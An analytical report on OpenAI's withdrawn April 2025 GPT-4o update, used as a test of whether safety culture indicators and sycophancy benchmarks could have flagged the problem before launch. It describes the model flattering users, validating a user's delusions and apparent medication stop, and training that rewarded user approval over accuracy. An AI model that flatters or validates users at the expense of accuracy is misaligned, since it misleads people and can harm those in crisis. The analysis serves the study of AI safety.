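# OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025 as a test of safety culture indicators

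## The withdrawn update and the idea of a culture indicator

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, began to release a new version of GPT-4o, the model that wrote ChatGPT's answers by default. The release was complete the next day, and complaints began immediately because ChatGPT was heaping praise on people and telling them they were geniuses. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it "has potential". Late on Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives before a conversation starts, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

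OpenAI introduced GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and by early May 2025 had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, all under the same name. Staff called the withdrawn April version HH and the late-March version that OpenAI restored in its place GG, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Some 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. GG was one of them, so the withdrawal did not remove all the updates he had criticized.

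Sycophancy here means a model's tendency to please or agree with the user, for example through flattery, at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. In a longer report of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts, and it linked this to worries about mental health and emotional over-reliance. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so the update fell short of the company's own standard.

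The same report describes how OpenAI tests a model before launch. Offline evaluations run the model on prepared prompts before real users see it. In expert testing, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", experienced staff use the model and judge how it behaves. In an A/B test, a small share of users gets the new model, and OpenAI compares their ratings and habits with those of other users. A model must also pass blocking checks before release. In April 2025 these dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users, and no test in the launch process tracked sycophancy. The offline evaluations and the A/B test looked good, but some expert testers felt that something was off. OpenAI launched anyway. This was an override, a decision to proceed despite a concern from the people whose job was to look for problems, and OpenAI later described it as "the wrong call".

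### Safety culture and its signs

When a company overrides an expert's concerns because its metrics look good, it may be making a single bad judgement. If it does so reliably, the problem is its safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats risk when safety competes with other goals.

The term "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. An international group of nuclear safety experts defined it in 1991, after the Chernobyl accident, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still uses that definition, under which safety issues get the attention their significance warrants "as an overriding priority". The IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016), a practical guide for nuclear operators, gives this history. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) puts more emphasis on conflict between goals. Its 2011 *Safety Culture Policy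 Statement* defines safety culture as the values and behaviour that result when leaders and staff commit "to emphasize safety over competing goals". The NRC adds nine traits, including a questioning attitude and an environment in which staff can raise concerns without fear of retaliation, and stresses their importance when safety conflicts with production, schedule or cost. At OpenAI, the competing goal was partly a usage figure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure.

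Writers on AI often prefer the phrase "risk culture" to "safety culture". Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, treat the two as the same idea. They say culture matters even where senior managers make all the large decisions, because people several levels below them create the risks and notice them first. Each layer of management has an incentive to pass good news upwards, so executives may hear only a small fraction of what they need to know.

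Nobody can observe a priority directly. The IAEA compares culture to an iceberg, with behaviour, words and documents above the waterline and the norms and assumptions that produce them below it. A culture indicator is something observable, such as a survey answer, an interview finding or a process record, that an assessor takes as a sign of those norms and assumptions. An adverse reading is a result that would have shown the assessor that something was wrong.

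The inference is unreliable in both directions, because a company with good habits can still ship a bad update and one with poor habits can avoid doing so for years by luck. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past sociotechnical disasters, warns that "a safety culture is not an instrument to be deployed". Culture affects which safety actions people regard as available and legitimate, but people still have to take those actions. The IAEA recommends culture assessments as a way for an organisation to learn about itself, but it expects few clear-cut results from them and warns that looking for faults makes people defensive.

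Testing whether an indicator would have given a warning before one particular launch therefore demands more of it than the IAEA does. The test is still fair, because people now propose to judge AI developers by such indicators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of the leading companies, recommends that auditors check not only whether safety policies exist but also whether the organisation actively looks for hidden weaknesses before they cause incidents.

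### Three families of indicator

The IAEA guide covers five ways of gathering evidence: document reviews, questionnaires, interviews, focus groups and observation. They sort into three families.

Process records are the documents an organisation produces in its work, such as policies, test results, notes of launch decisions, incident investigations and logs of concerns reported by staff. They show how the organisation intends to behave, which an assessor can compare with its conduct. Their weakness is that organisations write some of them mainly to satisfy outsiders. For an AI developer, useful records would include those of near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that companies treat near misses as data about the health of the whole deployment rather than dismiss them as stray anecdotes from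 users.

Staff surveys ask many people the same questions, usually anonymously, so an assessor can compare departments or ranks and repeat the survey later to see what has changed. The IAEA cautions that the resulting numbers look more exact than they are, that surveys may pick up symptoms and miss causes, and that a response rate under 70% makes the results even less valid. The questions matter just as much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the safety policies that AI companies publish, gives xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, 50% for risk culture and credits its policy for mentioning employee surveys. But that survey asks staff to forecast developments in AI, so it would reveal little about whether they feel able to object to a launch.

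Interviews and observation reveal what people do not put in writing. An interviewer can ask how a decision came about, follow up an odd answer and notice hesitation. An observer can watch a meeting and see who speaks and who gives way, and a focus group facilitator can see how power works among the people in the room. But interviewees are not anonymous and may take the interviewer for management's agent, and people behave differently when someone is watching. Even so, these methods have the best chance of picking up unease that has not been quantified. The IAEA counts gut feelings and intuition as "weak signals", early signs that something is not right. OpenAI's vibe check rests on much the same idea, but applies it to the model rather than the company.

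### The seven signs in the EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. A voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts, gives those companies one way to show that they comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Under Measure 8.3 of that chapter, signatories promise to promote "a healthy risk culture", and the measure lists seven examples of indicators of such a culture. In the table, the words in quotation marks are the Code's, and the right-hand column gives the evidence that an assessor would most naturally seek.

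| | Sign of a healthy risk culture in Measure 8.3 | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "setting the tone for a healthy systemic risk culture from the top", for example when leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff | Records, interviews |
| 2 | "allowing clear communication and challenge of decisions concerning systemic risk" | Interviews, observation |
| 3 | Incentives, and "sufficient independence of staff involved in systemic risk assessment and mitigation", that discourage excessive risk-taking and favour unbiased assessment | Records, interviews |
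| 4 | "anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks", know where to raise them and understand the framework | Surveys |
| 5 | "internal reporting channels are actively used and reports are acted upon appropriately" | Records |
| 6 | "annually informing workers of the Signatory's whistleblower protection policy" and keeping that policy easy to find | Records |
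| 7 | "not retaliating in any form" against anyone who, on reasonable grounds, gives the authorities work-related information about systemic risks | Records, interviews |

Only the fourth sign comes with its own method. All seven are examples joined by "and/or", so a company need not show every one. Measure 8.3 also sets no thresholds for how many staff must feel comfortable or how quickly a company must respond to a report.

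Most of the signs concern "systemic risk", and it is also unclear whether a flattering chatbot qualifies. The chapter lists public mental health among the areas that companies must consider when they identify possible risks, which is a reason to include it. But a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker chatbots can flatter. To apply Measure 8.3 to the April update, an assessor has to read "systemic risk" broadly, as something like serious risk to the model's users. Employees answering a survey that used the Code's wording might well read the phrase more narrowly.

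The list also came after the event. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission dates the Code to 10 July 2025, eleven weeks after the release of HH began, and names OpenAI among the signatories. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement to start a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI had made no commitment under Measure 8.3 in April, so it could not have broken one. Applying the seven signs to that month is a retrospective test of what an indicator would have shown before an event whose outcome is now known.

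The ideas were not new, though. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting wrote that the work had taken nine months and several rounds of comment from AI companies and others. Campos and colleagues had written about "tone at the top" and a culture of speaking up in February 2025, and the NRC's traits were fourteen years old. An assessor who visited OpenAI that spring could have thought of most of the seven without the Code.

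### What a smaller failure can test

Nuclear regulators developed their safety culture indicators partly by studying failures. After managers at the Millstone power station retaliated against whistleblowers, the NRC issued its 1996 policy on the freedom to raise safety concerns. After inspectors turned their attention to the damaged reactor vessel head at Davis-Besse, the NRC revised its oversight process so that inspections could better detect weak safety culture. It changed its indicators without waiting for a disaster. The IAEA classes Davis-Besse as a significant event and reserves the word "accident" for Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

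No AI developer has had a disaster of that kind, so nobody can check whether the signs in Measure 8.3 would have preceded one. The April update is a smaller test case, but unlike most failures, it has exact dates, an account from inside the company and an undisputed outcome, since OpenAI itself concluded that the update should not have launched. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) found OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage. Hill and Valentino-DeVries provide a partial check on OpenAI's account. They and their colleagues interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. In both accounts, testers had misgivings but favourable results from users outweighed them, though the accounts differ on how explicit the misgivings were.

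The April update (HH) was a smaller, contained failure within a longer and more serious one. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. It does not trace these cases to the few days when HH was live, and some of the conversations began earlier. A test of indicators on HH alone covers only the contained part. OpenAI also wrote its report on its own conduct within a week, and hindsight makes any early sign seem clearer than it was at the time.

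With those limits in mind, three questions can be put to each indicator.

1. **Would it have given an adverse reading before 24 April 2025?** That is the day the release began. A measure that turned bad only when users started to complain may help a company to recover, but it could not have stopped the launch.

2. **Could anyone have collected it then?** Some evidence existed but sat inside the company, like the Slack channel that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up to discuss sycophancy. Other evidence would have required somebody to run a survey or an audit first. Such audits are still unusual: *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes organisational safety audits as not common in AI. The answer can also differ between an OpenAI manager, an outside auditor with access to staff, and a member of the public.

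3. **Would it have pointed to this failure or only to general weakness?** A company that forgets its yearly notice about whistleblower protection has a lapse under the sixth sign, but nobody could infer from the lapse that the next model will flatter its users. Evidence that expert testers' doubts carry no weight against a good A/B result comes much closer. A specific reading gives managers a reason to hold one launch. A general one supports slower remedies, such as more frequent audits or a change in who signs off on releases.

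## What the update changed and what each test measured

### How OpenAI trained the update

A chatbot begins as a pre-trained model, which has learned to continue text but not to behave as an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant, and each of OpenAI's major updates to GPT-4o involved a new round of post-training. OpenAI describes two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals give each answer a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

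OpenAI uses several reward signals at once, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users. The weights given to these signals shape how the finished model behaves. OpenAI has not published the weights for any version of GPT-4o.

Staff test many small changes to this process separately, then combine them into one candidate model. The April candidate included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a person's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

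The change OpenAI explained most fully was a reward signal built from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. It is not quite clear how new this signal was. OpenAI's first statement described learning from thumbs ratings as normal practice, but a few days later the company called them an "additional reward signal" introduced in the April update. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the ratings this way before, despite collecting them for a couple of years. Perhaps it had used them indirectly. If the signal was new, the update changed training more than its low-key release suggested.

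In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) guesses from outside OpenAI at how the thumbs signal worked. A standard reward model learns from pairs of answers, one of which a rater preferred. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to a single answer, so Lambert thinks OpenAI trained a separate model to predict which answers would earn a thumbs-up. He also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answer, as always happens with thumbs ratings. Someone who asks about their own business plan will find it hard to notice that the answer flatters it.

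### How a new signal weakens an old one

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen even if nobody changes the primary signal.

Suppose a user asks about a weak business idea and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. A new signal for user approval scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the primary signal has the rest, the totals are:

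- candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*
- flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The two are equal when *w* is one third. Above that, training favours flattery.

| Weight on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| One third | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The primary signal still scores the candid answer higher by the same margin in every row, but it has less weight. The example also shows why separate tests can mislead. If two new signals each score the flattering answer higher, by as much as approval does, adding either one alone at a 20% weight leaves the candid answer ahead. Adding both makes the flattering answer win, although each change passed its own test.

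This resembles what OpenAI described, but OpenAI has not said how memory or fresher data would weaken a reward signal. It wrote about memory only that the feature sometimes makes sycophancy worse and that the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

Other research supports part of the diagnosis. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2026) examined three datasets that developers use to teach models which of two answers is better. Among answers to requests for advice, 38% of the preferred ones emotionally validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. Reinforcement learning can amplify even a small difference like this.

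*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about blaming preference training for sycophancy. The researchers measured sycophancy after each training stage in three models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

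That does not rule out the thumbs signal as a cause, because none of those developers was training on ratings from a live product with hundreds of millions of users. But it makes it more likely that GPT-4o was already sycophantic before the thumbs signal was added, and that part of the problem came from data used in earlier stages. Altman's remark that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic is consistent with this.

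The product also included a system message, which holds the instructions that OpenAI changed on 27 April. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) reports that Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". If that message contributed to the behavior users saw, a test of the model without it would have measured something different from the product.

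### What the review streams could show

OpenAI's review before a launch had five streams.

| Stream | What went in | What came out | Could it block a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Prepared prompts on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Scores, which OpenAI treated as a proxy for usefulness | OpenAI describes no such power |
| Expert testing | Extended use by experienced model designers | Impressions of how the model behaves | Not formally |
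| Safety evaluations | Mostly requests from malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | A judgement on whether the model met OpenAI's safety bar | Yes, for the harms covered |
| Frontier-risk checks and red teaming | Tests for dangerous capabilities and deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour | Evidence of severe risks or weak safeguards | Presumably, since OpenAI lists them under its safety evaluations |
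| Small A/B tests | Ordinary use by a small number of people | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | OpenAI describes no such power, but good results carried the April launch |

The offline evaluations included tests of personality, a category that includes sycophancy, but OpenAI concluded that they "weren't broad or deep enough" to catch it. OpenAI has not disclosed the tests, as Georgetown Law points out, so outsiders can only reason about what such tests tend to miss.

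Testers can often detect sycophancy only by comparing two answers. Under the Model Spec, the facts in an answer should not change with how the user phrases the question. To check this, a tester has to ask the same question as users with opposite opinions and see whether the facts change. Grading each answer separately will not reveal such a change. To recognise excessive praise, a grader also needs an independent idea of how good the user's work is.

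How much sycophancy a test finds also depends on the topics it covers. Willison quotes 2026 results from Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, which ran an automatic classifier over conversations in which people sought personal guidance. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. The pattern may differ for ChatGPT, but a set of prompts weighted towards maths and coding would mostly cover subjects that offer little to flatter. OpenAI later wrote that deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus at the time.

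Expert testing had the best chance of showing the fault, because the testers knew the Model Spec and could talk to the model freely. They noticed a change in tone and style, but none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. Lambert suggests that people inside AI companies may be slow to see such problems because many of them use carefully written prompts or special versions of a model, so their experience differs from an average user's. Memory widens this gap because its effect depends on what a person has told ChatGPT over weeks or months, and Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to build test personas that cover the full range of normal use.

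The safety evaluations could stop a launch, but they mostly tested whether a model would refuse to help malicious users. In April the harm came from the model agreeing with users, who usually had a bad idea or were in a troubled state of mind.

The prompts about suicide and health came closer. Georgetown Law describes a user who told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT congratulated the user for speaking the truth "so clearly and powerfully". A health test might have caught that reply if its prompts included people announcing a dangerous decision as well as people asking about one. OpenAI has not published its suicide and health prompts or the update's results on them. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, which are forms of misbehaviour by the model itself, but used those tests mainly to track progress.

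Frontier-risk checks test for capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. OpenAI ran them only on models that might be at the frontier, and reserved red teaming for those models and for risky new product features. It considered the April update fairly subtle and has not said whether it ran the checks or did any red teaming on it. The checks would not have caught flattery anyway, because flattery requires no dangerous capability. On 15 April, nine days before the release began, OpenAI also dropped "mass manipulation" from the risks it checked before deployment, according to Georgetown Law. That category might have prompted someone to consider the model's influence on users, but a test for deliberate persuasion would not necessarily have detected a habit of agreeing with them.

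### Why the A/B test pointed the wrong way

A/B tests are valuable because they put the actual product in front of real people. But the April tests had the same bias as the new reward signal, because training rewarded answers that users would rate highly and the tests partly measured how highly users rated them.

In the worked example, switching from the candid to the flattering answer raises approval from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers the primary score from 0.8 to 0.6. A trial that records only approval shows a large improvement. The more strongly training pushes the model towards approval, the better the trial's result, so a good result could not be independent evidence that the update was sound.

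Return visits have a similar weakness. A rise in the return rates that OpenAI was watching could mean that people found the chatbot useful, enjoyed its praise, or had begun to depend on it. In its first statement, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

*GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of OpenAI's report, argues that thumbs ratings and A/B tests both push a model towards sycophancy, and that both also fail when the median and mean results call for different behaviour. Rare, serious harm is one such case. To use invented figures again, if the update badly affected one user in 10,000, a trial with 20,000 people would include about two of them, and their ratings would barely change the average. In a release to 500 million people, it would badly affect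 50,000.

A/B tests can measure sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI measured how often sycophancy occurred in a random sample of answers from early trials of GPT-5. It was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. The April trial could have included the same kind of measurement if somebody had defined sycophancy and written a way to grade it.

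### Whether a usable sycophancy test existed

OpenAI was already researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but it had not made any of this work part of its launch process. Researchers outside the company had published tests of sycophancy more than two years before the update.

In 2022 researchers at Anthropic used language models to write large sets of test questions, including a set on sycophancy. In each prompt, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions on politics, philosophy or research into language technology. The score is the share of answers that match the user's view. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article on the withdrawn update, quotes the study's conclusion that reinforcement learning from human feedback "does not train away sycophancy and may actively incentivize models to retain it".

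The questions were public and easy to run. *OpenAI base models are not sycophantic at any size* describes how an outsider ran them on OpenAI's older models in a notebook and found that 400 questions were enough for a stable average.

A second Anthropic study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), tested behaviour closer to the April failure. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, summarise the behaviours the study covered: changing an answer to suit the user's beliefs, changing feedback to suit the user's preferences, and repeating the user's mistakes. The feedback test is the closest to the praise for a soggy cereal cafe.

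The study also identified a possible cause of sycophancy. In tests on 266 common misconceptions, the models that developers use to predict human preferences often favoured a convincing answer that confirmed the misconception over an accurate one. Georgetown Law lists public datasets from both Anthropic studies.

Other researchers tested whether a model gives way under pressure. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Laban and colleagues, in which asking only "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers on average across ten models. SycEval, which Fanous and colleagues posted in February 2025, applied pressure more systematically. The model answers a mathematical or medical question, and a challenger then contradicts it with up to four levels of rebuttal, ending with a fabricated citation. The United Nations University (UNU) reports in its summary that once a model had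 given way, it kept agreeing with the user in 78.5% of later interactions.

SycEval was available two months before the April release but would probably have missed the update's main symptom. *FIGS* (2026), a newer benchmark, notes that SycEval grades only whether the answer is correct, so a correct answer with unwarranted praise passes. The wider literature also focused more on correctness than on praise. Of 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 covered models that abandon correct answers to please the user, 12 covered praise and flattery, and 11 covered endorsement of the user's emotions.

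Models rank differently depending on which kind of sycophancy a test measures. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, the benchmark by Cheng and colleagues.

ELEPHANT suits the April failure better, although it appeared in May 2025, after the withdrawal. Cheng and colleagues define sycophancy as excessive protection of a user's self-image. They gave 11 models 3,027 requests for advice and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members had agreed that the poster was in the wrong. GPT-4o judged whether each answer validated the user, avoided direct guidance or accepted the user's framing. Three human experts checked 450 of its judgements, and GPT-4o matched their majority view at least 83% of the time on each measure.

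The researchers also tested moral consistency by presenting each of 1,591 disputes from both sides, to see whether a model would tell both parties that they had done nothing wrong. The table gives the results for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o.

| Measure | GPT-4o, November 2024 | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Advice requests: validates the user | 56 points above humans | 50 points above |
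| Advice requests: avoids direct guidance | 78 points above | 63 points above |
| Author in the wrong: validates the author | 76 points above | 50 points above |
| Author in the wrong: avoids direct guidance | 87 points above | 57 points above |
| Clears both sides of the same dispute | 40% of cases | 48% of cases |

On the posts where the author was at fault, GPT-4o scored highest of all 11 models for both validation and avoidance of direct guidance. So five months before HH, a version of GPT-4o was already far more likely than people to comfort someone in the wrong. This supports the view that the April update worsened an existing tendency.

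*The User Is Always… a Genius!* identifies the November 2024 version as the one OpenAI restored, which would make these the replacement's scores. The New York Times, however, reported that OpenAI restored GG.

No published result covers HH itself. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) records that OpenAI never offered a fixed, dated copy of any GPT-4o version later than November 2024. Developers could use the current ChatGPT version under the label chatgpt-4o-latest, but the model behind that label changed over time, and OpenAI removed the label in February 2026.

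Later tests give a rough picture of the versions that followed. In August 2025 OpenAI scored the latest GPT-4o at 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model at 0.052 on its own new offline test, where lower is better.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), by Kirgis and colleagues, used one language model to play users in 14 high-risk or exploratory scenarios and another to grade the replies turn by turn. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the average scores from that study. GPT-4o scored 1.98 for sycophancy through the developer interface and 1.66 in ChatGPT, whereas GPT-5 scored 0.77 and 0.78. The gap for GPT-4o may be noise, since Kirgis and colleagues reported no significance test for it, but it is one more reason to test the product as users receive it. They also found that GPT-5's results reversed between tests in August and October, so even a good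 score can become outdated.

People outside OpenAI quickly built tests once they knew what to look for. On 30 April, six days after the release began, Thacker (2025) published *Introducing the Glazing Score*, which presents a sycophancy benchmark made with a friend ("glazing" is slang for excessive flattery). By 4 May Lambert was recommending another, *Syco-bench*. Its four parts measure whether a model sides with the user against a friend, mirrors the user's opinions, prefers an idea because the user had it, and plays along with delusions. *Syco-bench* tested each model with and without the system message from its company's website. That comparison would have helped to detect the problem McLaughlin described. Scores on the four parts were only weakly related, so a model could do well on one and badly on another.

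Steven Adler, who used to lead tests for dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, wondered in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* what tests for sycophancy would have shown if the company had run them. A simple pass mark might have shown little. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that every model in its comparison offered users more supporting than opposing arguments, with no significant trend since 2024. On the 2022 Anthropic questions, the finished models that Yang and colleagues tested agreed with the user between 91.7% and 93.5% of the time. If GG had already scored that high, HH's score would have had little room to rise, even if HH were much more flattering in conversation.

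A more useful check would have compared HH with GG on the same prompts, including personal ones, and looked for an increase in sycophancy. OpenAI had both models in April and could have run this comparison with existing methods, though it would still have needed to decide how large an increase should stop a launch. Users noticed flattery and unwarranted praise within a day, and the 106 experts whom Ye and colleagues surveyed reliably counted both as sycophancy, although researchers disagree about some subtler cases, such as softened criticism.

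## The testers' warning and the decision to launch

Most of what the public knows about the decision to launch HH comes from OpenAI's report of 2 May 2025 and an investigation that Hill and Valentino-DeVries published that November. The two accounts agree on the main events but differ on how clearly the testers described the problem and on which results outweighed their doubts.

### From the March emails to the rollback

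In March 2025 Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many puzzling emails. The senders felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to a few senior colleagues and asked them to look into it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this "got it on our radar" as behaviour the company had not seen before.

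The emails arrived weeks before HH's release, so they were evidence of a problem with earlier versions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report what Altman's colleagues found, or whether anyone working on the April update heard about the emails. OpenAI also could do little to check how common such conversations were, because its investigations team looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress.

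A month before HH, OpenAI also had a reason to be wary of treating more frequent use as a sign of success. In autumn 2024 its safety researchers had worked with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to study how ChatGPT affected people's emotional well-being. They surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. OpenAI published the research on 21 March, according to Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit against the company. The result does not show that heavy use caused harm, because lonely people may talk to a chatbot more.

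Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the April update. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, hoping to improve its science, coding and intuition. They kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations, then compared these in A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of one version, called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, gave HH a "vibe check" and said it felt off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

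| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Altman and other leaders receive the emails |
| 21 March | OpenAI publishes its research on emotional well-being |
| Late March | OpenAI releases GG |
| Before 24 April | OpenAI compares candidate versions, testers voice doubts about HH, and OpenAI decides to launch it |
| Thursday 24 April | The release of HH begins |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete, and Altman announces it on X |
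| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decides to withdraw HH and, late that night, changes the system message |
| Monday 28 April | Staff meet in an improvised "war room", and the rollback to GG begins |
| Tuesday 29 April | The rollback finishes after about 24 hours, and OpenAI publishes its first statement |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its longer report |

The fourth row covers the whole decision. Neither account gives a date for any step in it, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how long the testers had with HH.

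OpenAI later wrote that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. But Altman posted on X that Friday that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality", and Model Behavior had doubts about the personality.

The Sunday change hints at what OpenAI thought had gone wrong. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted what he said were the hidden system messages from before and after the fix, and Goldman (2025) reported the differences in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*. The launch version included instructions to "adapt to the user's tone and preference" and to try to match the user's "vibe". The new one included an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". If Pliny's texts are genuine, OpenAI was using the word "sycophantic" in its instructions to the model two days after the release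 was complete. The two accounts differ mainly on how many people inside the company had used the word about HH before the launch.

### What the testers said

OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, where some testers felt only that the model was "slightly off".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more definite complaint, that HH tried too hard to keep conversations going and gave users exaggerated validation. Three employees told them that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy.

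Both accounts could be true. OpenAI's statement covers only the hands-on testing, and in the same sentence the company acknowledged that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Members of Model Behavior might have named the problem among themselves and then given a milder verdict on HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention the Slack channel before describing the decision to launch, but do not say when the team created it.

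The two accounts also have different weaknesses. OpenAI wrote within days of the events, when memories were fresh, but it had an interest in describing the warning as vague, because ignoring a clear warning looks worse. The employees spoke to the Times months later, after lawsuits and reports of deaths had shown how serious the problem could be, so they may have remembered their colleagues' doubts as sharper than they were. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the remark that HH "felt off" to a member of Model Behavior, but they do not say who gave the more detailed description or whether anyone described the problem that way before the launch.

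The accounts agree that people assigned to judge the model's behaviour had misgivings before the release. OpenAI's account also shows that the decision-makers knew of these misgivings, since it describes the choice as whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It is unclear whether the decision-makers heard the word "sycophancy" or only that something felt wrong.

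Some retellings remove this uncertainty. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of the Times investigation, says that the Model Behavior team warned against the release and that management approved it to prioritise engagement. In the investigation itself, Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report a recommendation to delay, or the name or rank of anyone who approved the launch. They write only that "performance metrics won out over vibes".

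The order of the tests is also unclear. OpenAI's general description of its process puts expert testing before A/B tests, which begin once the company believes a model is a promising improvement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries place the vibe check after HH had won its A/B trial. If the testers went first, OpenAI could have designed the trial to investigate their doubts. Otherwise, they were objecting to a version that had already won, and their colleagues had a result to defend.

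### Which results outweighed them

OpenAI wrote that it launched the model because of "positive signals" from users who had tried it, but did not say what those signals were. It said its A/B tests measure usage patterns, among other things, so the signals could have included the daily return rate, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries name.

If OpenAI relied only on ratings and preferences, it mistook what people liked in the moment for what was good for them. It would be stronger evidence of a cultural problem if OpenAI also relied on return visits, because a measure of ChatGPT's commercial success would then have helped to outweigh a concern about its behaviour. The NRC's definition of safety culture is about this kind of conflict.

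OpenAI does not accept that the two goals conflict. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company watches return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT "useful enough to come back to". That inference is reasonable for a spreadsheet program but less convincing for ChatGPT, whose heaviest users had the worst outcomes in OpenAI's own research.

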